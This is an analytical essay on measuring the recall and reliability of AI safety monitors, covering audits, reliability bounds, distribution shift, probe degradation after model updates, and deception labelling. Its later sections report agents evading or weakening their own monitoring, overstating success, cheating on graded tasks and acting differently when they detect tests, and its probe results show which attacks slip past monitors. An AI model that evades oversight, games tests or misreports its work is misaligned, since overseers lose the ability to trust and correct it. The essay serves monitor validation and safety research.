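Real incidents would make better test cases than rewordings, but developers often find them by checking the monitor's alarms. Incidents found this way can't be used to measure the monitor's recall, because the monitor has already caught every one of them. At 90 correct alarms a month, the hypothetical developer would need about 33 months to collect 2,995 harmful trajectories, and all of them would have this problem.

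This problem, called verification bias, is well known in medicine, where doctors often give the definitive test only to patients who screened positive. If the developer's staff check all 10,089 alarms and confirm 90, they measure precision exactly but learn nothing about misses. The same result could come from a monitor that missed 10 harmful trajectories (90% recall), 90 (50%) or 900 (9%).

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to find errors in language models' answers, gives a formula that links recall to the errors nobody reviews. In the terms used here:

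Harmful share of unflagged cases = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged)

For the invented monitor, the harmful share of unflagged cases is 0.0001 × 0.10 / 0.98991, or about one in 99,000. A developer who knows the base rate and the share of cases flagged can calculate this figure from recall, or recall from this figure. *Auditing the Judge* points out that the two are therefore not independent evidence. A safety case that cites both high recall and a low harmful share of unflagged cases may be counting one result twice.

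### A random audit of unflagged trajectories

To learn about misses in real use, someone has to read trajectories that the monitor didn't flag. OpenAI, for example, checks a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through.

Suppose the invented developer's reviewers read a random 5% of the month's 989,911 unflagged trajectories, or about 49,500, and find no harm. Each harmful unflagged trajectory had a 5% chance of being in the sample. If there were 59, the chance of sampling none would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so with 95% confidence there are at most 58. The rule of three gives about 60. The monitor has 90 confirmed detections, so the audit supports a recall claim of only about 90 / (90 + 60), or 60%.

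A larger audit supports a stronger claim, if it also finds nothing:

| Share audited | Trajectories read | Harmful trajectories that may remain | Recall supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,899 | 298 | 23% |
| 5% | 49,496 | 58 | 61% |
| 10% | 98,991 | 28 | 76% |
| 25% | 247,478 | 10 | 90% |

At half an hour per trajectory, the 5% audit would take about 157 people a full month, compared with 32 people to check the alarms. The monitor misses 10 harmful trajectories, and there is a 60% chance that the audit sample would include none of them. If reviewers found exactly one, the best estimate would be 20 misses in total, and the audit would support a recall claim of only 49%.

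Results become more useful as they accumulate. Over a year, the monitor would catch 1,080 harmful trajectories and miss 120, and 5% audits would find about six of the misses. Finding six would put recall between roughly 80% and 96%. This range assumes that the agents and the monitor stay the same all year, which is unlikely if the developer releases several models a year.

These figures assume that the audit misses nothing. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful trajectories they read, a 5% audit is effectively a 2.5% audit. Up to 118 harmful trajectories may then remain, and the supported recall falls to 43%. The developer can estimate how many harmful trajectories reviewers miss by planting known examples among those they read. A larger sample doesn't help with kinds of harm that neither the monitor nor the reviewers can recognise.

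Auditing only the unflagged trajectories with the highest scores can't bound the total number of misses, though it may find more of them per hour, because the monitor may have given the worst misses low scores. A developer can check high-scoring trajectories more often as long as every trajectory has a known chance of selection and the calculation takes those chances into account.

A small first audit can show where further checks are most useful. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines errors in AI-generated labels used in statistical analyses. In one application to LinkedIn data, a first audit of 350 records found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the method directed the second audit to unflagged records. With a different labelling rule, misses and false positives contributed about equally to the bias, so the second audit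 covered both flagged and unflagged records.

### The remaining 5% of doubt

Suppose an expert has examined all this evidence and is 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate is at most 5%. Entering 5% in the formula for unstopped events would wrongly treat that bound as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows what the expert can safely claim.

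Their method assumes the worst case that fits the expert's statement. With 95% probability, the miss rate is exactly 5%, the highest value the claim allows. With the other 5%, the monitor misses everything. The chance that it misses the next harmful trajectory is then:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975

The expert can therefore guarantee only that the miss rate is at most 9.75%, almost twice the original figure. In general, if y is the claimed rate and x is the doubt about the claim, the bound is x + y − xy, which can never be lower than x. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 from a claim of one in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in that claim.

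Bishop and colleagues call this result "very conservative". Evidence from further successful use quickly improves it, because a monitor that has caught a harmful trajectory cannot miss everything. By their formula, one further catch lowers the 9.75% bound to 6.2%, and ten catches without a miss lower it to 5.2%. These must be new cases, because the expert has already used the earlier ones to reach 95% confidence. However many catches follow, the bound never falls below 5%, because the expert has not said how likely smaller miss rates are.

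The 9.75% applies to one randomly chosen trajectory. It implies up to 9.75 expected misses among 100 harmful trajectories, but in the worst case there is a 5% chance that the monitor misses all 100. The same uncertainty about the monitor applies to every trajectory, so it doesn't average out over the month.

This doubt matters in practice because a safety assessment can be badly wrong even after a thorough and costly process. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

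### Why tests cannot establish extreme reliability

For some kinds of harm, a miss rate of 5% or even 0.1% would be far too high. To show by testing alone that a monitor misses fewer than one in a million harmful cases, a developer would need it to catch about three million independent cases without a miss. The hypothetical agents produce 100 harmful trajectories a month, so collecting three million would take 2,500 years. The developer could generate artificial cases faster, but would struggle to create three million independent ones.

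Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run about ten billion hours before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

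Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different calculation. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has only even odds of working for another 1,000. Similarly, if an observer initially considers every recall from 0% to 100% equally likely and then sees the monitor make 59 catches in a row, the chance of another 59 without a miss is about 50%.

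Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and later repairs bring smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and repairs. Testing had taken 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054, but testing had taken 70 times as long. A developer who retrains a monitor after every miss may find that progress slows in the same way. A repair can also introduce new faults, so the retrained monitor needs fresh tests.

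### Evidence that can add to tests

An extreme claim therefore needs support beyond a long run of successes. A developer's record with earlier monitors can provide only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1) / (n + 2), if we start with no prior opinion. This gives 92% after ten successful monitors, provided the new monitor is similar to the old ones. For a small change to a proven system, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, derive bounds that combine test results with the claim that the new version is an improvement, but that claim still needs justification.

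Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed set of test cases. In an illustrative calculation by Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 harmless responses to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe systems, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The developer therefore has to measure how often the attackers beat a system with a known weakness, and estimate how often they beat a sound one.

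Mathematical proof can help with simple parts of a system. A developer might prove that no tool call can run until the monitor has received it, although the proof would apply to a formal description of the software and could contain errors. If it is reasonable to believe that a part has no faults, long failure-free use can support ever stronger claims about it. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 95% confident that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. After 1,000 demands without failure, the guaranteed failure rate is 0.052%. If the expert also gave a 50% chance to the system being perfect, the guaranteed rate would be 0.019%. Such a belief in perfection might be plausible for a short rule that blocks one command, but hardly for a language model that judges whether behaviour is harmful.

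Developers can also test parts of a system separately and combine the results. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes how to derive a cautious bound for a whole system from failure-free tests of its components. The hypothetical developer could test detection and the staff's response separately. The combined claim would still depend on the developer correctly describing how the parts interact.

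Littlewood and Strigini doubt that any combination of such evidence would be enough to show extreme reliability, and they suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need a nearly perfect component. For example, the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues report that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

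The invented developer could make a similar change by restricting what the agents can do. If tighter permissions reduced harmful attempts from 100 a month to 10, a monitor with 90% recall would miss about one a month. Without the restriction, the developer would need 99% recall for the same result, and at least 299 independent harmful test cases to support that figure.

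## When deployment differs from the validation data

The sample-size calculations assume that harmful trajectories in deployment come from the same population as those in the test. Any difference between the cases in the validation set and those a monitor processes in deployment is called a distribution shift, and a larger test does not protect against it. With 20,000 harmful test trajectories, the developer could measure recall on the test population to within half a percentage point, but recall in deployment the next month could still fall outside that range.

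### Kinds of shift

The simplest shift changes only the base rate. In the earlier example, this cut the hypothetical monitor's precision from 98.9% to 0.9% but left its recall at 90%.

The mix of cases can also change. Agents might start to steal data more often and delete it less often, which affects recall if the monitor detects one of these better than the other. A change in the mix of harmless cases can affect the false alarm rate, for example if harder tasks cause more honest failures.

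Third, the definition of "harmful" may change. Suppose the developer starts counting the deletion of temporary files without permission as harm. If this adds 50 harmful trajectories a month and the monitor flags 5 of them, recall falls from 90% (90 of 100) to 63% (95 of 150), even though the agents and the monitor behave as before.

Finally, the developer may replace the monitored model, give it new tools or let it work with longer inputs. A new model can do harm in new ways. It also produces different activations from the same text, which is a problem for an activation probe. Changes to the surrounding software can also affect a monitor's inputs. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide to AI in medical centres, warns that changes to a hospital's record system can alter a model's inputs without any change in the patients. Similarly, a new log format that cuts off long tool results could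 alter an agent monitor's inputs without any change in the agent's behaviour. The monitored model can also cause a shift itself by adapting to the monitor.

| What changes | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Holds | Holds | Changes | Holds |
| Mix of harmful cases | Can change | Holds | Can change | Can change |
| Mix of harmless cases | Holds | Can change | Can change | Can change |
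| Meaning of "harmful" | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Monitored model, tools or input length | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### A changed mix of harmful cases

Suppose that 180 of the 200 harmful trajectories in the validation set are of type A, in which the agent runs an openly destructive command, and 20 are of type B, in which it steals data through steps that each look harmless. The monitor caught 171 of type A (95%) and 9 of type B (45%), which makes 180 in total. Its overall recall is a weighted average:

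0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If type A makes up only four-tenths of the harmful trajectories in deployment, the average becomes:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%

The monitor would then miss 35 of the month's 100 harmful trajectories instead of 10, even though its recall for each type is unchanged from the test. A safety case that reports recall by type lets readers redo this calculation for other mixes. But the figure for type B is uncertain, because 9 out of 20 gives a 95% interval of 23% to 68%.

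There is also a limit to how far recall can fall under any shift of this kind. Let P be the distribution of harmful cases in validation and Q their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The cases that the monitor flags form one such set. Recall is the probability of that set, under P in validation and under Q in deployment, so the two recalls cannot differ by more than the distance:

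Recall in deployment ≥ recall in validation − total variation distance

In the example, if the cases within each type stay the same, the distance is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees only 40% recall, compared with the actual 65%. If a monitor caught every case of type A and none of type B, its recall would fall from 90% to 40%, exactly the bound.

The bound holds only if the monitor and its threshold are the same in validation and deployment. It starts from the true recall in validation, which may be lower than the measured 90%. For an activation probe, P and Q must describe activations, since those are the probe's inputs. The same bound applies to false alarms. A distance of only 0.01 between the harmless cases in validation and those in deployment could double the invented monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 2%.

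### Why the distance is hard to measure

To claim a recall of 80% in deployment from a true validation recall of 90%, the developer would have to show that the distance is at most 0.10. That requires a sample of real harmful cases, and the monitor caught most of the ones the developer knows about. After the shift in the example, the monitor catches 38 trajectories of type A and 27 of type B. Type A makes up 58% of the caught cases but only 40% of all harmful cases, so the caught cases make the shift look smaller than it is. A type that the monitor never catches would not appear among them.

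A random audit avoids this bias but finds very few harmful trajectories. If it found ten and four were of type A, the 95% interval for the share of type A would run from 12% to 74%. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 51% to 82%, even if the recall for each type were known exactly.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because no two trajectories are identical. Even two samples from the same population would share no trajectories, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1. The developer can instead sort trajectories into types, or train a classifier to tell validation cases from deployment cases. If the classifier labels 70% of deployment cases and 20% of validation cases as "deployment", the distance is at least 0.5. Finer types or a better classifier might reveal a larger difference, so these methods give only a minimum for the distance, while the bound on recall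 needs a maximum.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known medical detector performed worse elsewhere than its developer had reported. Epic, which makes patient-record software, developed a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

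In 2021, Wong and co-authors published an independent test of the model on patients at Michigan Medicine. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that they found an AUROC of 0.63, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 33 and raised about 240 false alarms. Hundreds of health systems were already using the model by then, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring*.

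*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs in external tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so the pooled figure is a poor predictor of performance at any one hospital.

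Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of algorithm, which learns from each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Local training may have contributed to the improvement, but Epic changed the algorithm at the same time. The new version still had low precision, sent staff many alerts, and performed differently across institutions. The study recommends that each hospital run its own validation.

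### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

AI monitors can fail in the same way when their inputs change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on very long ones takes a lot of computing resources. They then tested the probes on several kinds of prompt, including long ones made by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

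The table shows some of the results. The first four columns of figures are miss rates, and the last is the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts. In the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the harmful request in a story.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Rewritten attacks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
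| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over every token. An attack of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about 0.1% of the tokens in that average, so the harmless code around it mostly determines the score. The attention probe can give more weight to suspicious tokens but still missed 88% of the long attacks. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score high. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

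The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It performed nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. The shift also affected the language-model reviewers. Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks, while the larger Flash model missed 6%.

Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, which become harmful only over the course of a conversation, and 42% of rewritten attacks. No monitor performed best on every test set.

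A single summary figure can hide failures this large. Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into one weighted average, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as misses. The weighted error was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the selected probe, although the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3%.

The study covers one kind of misuse, and many of its results have wide margins of error. The researchers also selected their probe after comparing test results, which may slightly overstate its performance. The differences on long attacks are far too large for the margins of error or the selection to explain. Google DeepMind has used the findings in probes that now run in Gemini products.

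### Probes after a model update

Replacing the monitored model can make a probe unreliable even if the prompts stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of update. These included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further.

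Quantisation did little damage to the probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of 840 tests and never fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and ended below 0.70 in about one in seven. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile.

The change in AUROC did not reliably indicate how much recall was lost. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. For personal data, the median fall in AUROC was 0.089, but recall fell by only 6.7 points.

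Those recall figures assume a false alarm rate of 1% both before and after the update. A deployed monitor usually keeps its old threshold, so its false alarm rate can change too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

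False alarms rose the most, from 1.0% to 15.1% of harmless prompts, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. In the hypothetical developer's traffic, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms a month instead of 10,000.

An update can change a detector's false alarm rate substantially without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, about 9% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. If it instead lowers every score by that amount, only about 0.04% do, and recall falls as well. AUROC stays the same in both cases because every harmful prompt keeps its position relative to every harmless one. In 63 tests for which they had registered predictions, Shire and Kim found that changes in the average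 and spread of harmless scores accounted for the new false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases.

Four of the comparisons involved replacing one released, instruction-tuned model with the next, which is probably closest to what a developer does when updating a product.

| Update | False alarm rate, relative to before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
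| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to 3.1 | 2.25 times | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 times | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying because the monitor's recall fell by half while false alarms almost disappeared. Staff who saw only the alarms might mistake this for an improvement. After the Qwen update, recall fell by almost five points while false alarms hardly changed.

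Eight of the ten large increases in false alarms occurred in the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. But the two halves also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not be the cause. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) provides some further evidence that a probe's ranking carries over to an updated model. In four families of models, probes trained on a base model were about as accurate on its instruction-tuned successor and on a version trained to imitate a reasoning model. The paper still concludes that thresholds need to be recalibrated on each new dataset.

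It is unclear why Duan found large falls in AUROC and Shire and Kim did not. Duan fine-tuned the models himself, and his probes read only the last token of a prompt, whereas theirs averaged over many tokens. All these experiments used fairly small open models and single prompts, so the exact figures may not hold for monitors of long agent trajectories.

### Remedies and their assumptions

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting can correct the recall figure. The calculation that gave 65% did this, in effect giving each type A case in the validation set a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 and each type B case a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Reweighting assumes that recall within each type is unchanged and that the validation set contains every type that occurs in deployment, since no weight can make up for a type with no test cases. It also makes the estimate less certain, because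 the 20 type B cases now count for more in total than the 180 type A cases. The 200 cases carry about as much information as 53 equally weighted ones, and the 95% interval for the 65% runs from roughly 52% to 78%.

Conformal methods guarantee a limit on a detector's error rate without a model of how scores are distributed. Suppose the developer has 199 harmful calibration cases, sets the threshold at the 20th-lowest score and flags everything at or above it. If a new harmful case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 20 / 200, or 10%. The guarantee fails if the population changes. It also covers only the average over all harmful cases, so recall could be 90% overall but 45% on type B. The monitors that missed their false alarm target in Gao's AgentDojo test had thresholds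 with a similar guarantee. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before a model update may also violate the assumption that cases come from the same population.

Another approach is to test the monitor in settings that its developer left out of training. Kramár and colleagues did this with long prompts and found that the attention probe did badly on them. The method assumes that the next unfamiliar setting will differ from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other. If a developer tested five settings, and all settings were random draws from one population, a sixth would have a one-in-six chance of being the hardest. But real changes in deployment, such as a new kind of tool, are rarely random draws.

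A developer can also combine monitors that respond differently to a shift. Kramár and colleagues sent the roughly 8% of cases with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lowered the overall error. This helps with an unfamiliar attack only if its probe score is uncertain, because the language model never receives cases with confidently low scores.

In a silent trial, the monitor runs on real traffic but staff do not see its alarms. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends this for hospitals because it shows how many alerts a tool raises under real conditions. For the invented monitor, a trial of 10,000 trajectories would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the false alarm rate fairly well. It would include only about one harmful trajectory, too few to estimate recall. The developer would also need another safeguard during the trial, such as tighter permissions for the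 agents. To apply the results after the trial, the developer would have to assume that later traffic resembles the trial traffic.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent data with earlier data and alerts staff when the two differ. Shire and Kim tested several such checks on 156 combinations of model update, dataset and model layer. They counted an update as damaging if it at least doubled the false alarm rate or cut it by half or more.

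| Check after the update | Damaging updates flagged | Other updates correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC, or AUROC below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between old and new scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| False alarm rate estimated from the average and spread of scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |

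The general test for any difference raised an alarm on almost half of the updates that did no damage, while checks aimed at the false alarm rate did better. Similarity between the old and new models' internal states was also misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3 8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false alarm rate roughly tripled.

The last three checks in the table use only harmless prompts, so they cannot show whether recall has dropped. Checks on all of a monitor's traffic have nearly the same weakness, because almost all of that traffic is harmless. Suppose the invented developer compares 10,000 trajectories from this month with 10,000 from last month. Each sample contains about one harmful trajectory, so the test would almost certainly miss even a complete change in the mix of harms.

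Counting alarms over the whole month would not help much. When recall falls from 90% to 65%, the expected number of alarms falls from 10,089 to 10,064. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 from month to month by chance, so a drop of 25 would be hard to notice.

Tracking the types of harm among confirmed alarms is more useful. Before the shift, about 86 of the 90 correct alarms would be type A and 4 would be type B. Afterwards, 38 would be type A and 27 would be type B, which is an obvious change. This works only for types of harm that the monitor sometimes catches.

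### Retesting after an update

Duan recommends that developers retest probes by default whenever they fine-tune the monitored model, and run quick checks after quantising it. He also trained a separate model to predict which probes an update would damage most. Its predictions can help a developer decide which probes to test first, but Duan warns against using them instead of a test.

Some of the AUROC a detector loses when the model is updated is easy to recover. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map that converts the updated model's activations approximately back to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Shire and Kim measured the false alarm rate at the old threshold after applying maps of this kind. With one type of map, the rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5, in either direction,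 in all 27 cases. With another type, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27.

Resetting the threshold is simpler. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In nine comparisons, this brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target. The new threshold did not always restore recall. After the Mistral 7B update with the largest rise in false alarms, recall was 35% with the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. On a second dataset, it fell from 71% to 63%.

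The developer needs harmful cases to measure recall. Replaying the 200 old trajectories through the new model would show whether a probe still recognises them, but the new agents may do harm in other ways. The developer therefore has to run the new agents through situations that could lead to harm and have reviewers label the results.

A small test can reveal a large fall in recall. Suppose the developer collects 30 new harmful trajectories and opens an investigation if the monitor catches fewer than 25. If recall has fallen to 65%, the monitor has only about a 2% chance of passing. If recall is still 90%, there is about a 7% chance of an unnecessary investigation. But passing this test is weak evidence for a precise claim. If the monitor catches 27 of the 30, the 95% interval for recall runs from 73% to 98%, so a safety case that depends on a recall of at least 85% would need a much larger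 test of the new model.

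## Misbehaviour that adapts to monitoring or leaves no trace

Recall is an average over harmful cases that people collected or staged, so a larger test makes the figure more precise only for the kinds of harm it includes. An agent that behaves differently under test, or that avoids detection, may do other kinds of harm. Some harmful trajectories also look exactly like harmless ones, and no amount of similar data would help a monitor tell them apart.

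### Staged and natural misbehaviour

Real harmful trajectories are scarce, so developers often stage their own. They can instruct a model to misbehave, train it to do so, or build a scenario that gives it a reason to. These methods produce plenty of test cases, but the cases may not resemble the harm that agents do unprompted. Measured miss rates depend on how researchers produced the test misbehaviour.

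An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that staged misbehaviour can be narrow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved more widely only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. A developer who tested a monitor on this model would learn mostly about cheating on graded tasks, which may have little in common with the theft of customer data.

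Natural cases avoid this problem, and they are not always rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of monitor evasion and of overstated success, each in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That is roughly 170 sessions each, nearly as many as the 200 harmful trajectories in the invented developer's validation set. But a search like this can find only misbehaviour that the searchers know how to recognise.

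### The labelling problem for deception

To measure a deception detector's recall, a developer needs confirmed cases of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Reviewers can check whether an agent deleted a database by looking at the database, but to label a statement as strategic deception, they need to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

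A deceptive act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may simply be responding to the name. To tell a reflex from planned deception, researchers have to change the situation, for example by making the listener sceptical, and see whether the behaviour changes in a way that fits a plan.

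Role-play causes a second problem, because a model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. In MASK, a test of honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real products.

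Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped a MASK character when they told it to stop role-playing.

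These doubts can make a recall figure almost meaningless. Suppose 200 trajectories are labelled deceptive, but 150 are role-play and 50 are strategic deception. If a detector flags 180 of the 200, its recall on strategic deception could be anywhere from 60%, if all 20 misses are strategic deception, to 100%, if none are.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still need to know what it believes.
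- They could train a false belief into a model and then study its lies, but they would have to check that the training had worked.
- They could study natural behaviour, although this often has several possible explanations.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple deception also works on strategic deception, but they couldn't confirm this without real examples.
- They could take labels from the model's visible reasoning, which works fairly well for current models but may not for future ones.

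The difficulty with natural behaviour has already arisen in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that, after internal agents weakened their own monitoring, OpenAI could not say whether the agents had misunderstood the monitoring's purpose or tended to evade it, and planned paired evaluations to find out.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can yet test whether deception detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors fail. The problem is much smaller for claims about actions. The hypothetical developer does not have to decide what an agent believed to test whether a monitor detects it copying credentials. The developer would have to decide this if the safety case needed the monitor to detect hidden intentions.

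### Behaviour in tests and in production

Test cases may also be unrepresentative because the model recognises the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model did best. The study did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

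If a model recognises a test, the results can be distorted in either direction. The model may behave well to pass, or badly because it assumes its actions have no real consequences. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war when researchers told them the test was about alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) warns that a model may also misbehave more than it would in deployment if it believes its environment is simulated.

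In December 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, and called this somewhat surprising. The finding comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' test results with their decisions in production. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production runs.

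The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in a test, but success rates moved substantially in opposite directions when they named the correct purpose or an incorrect one.

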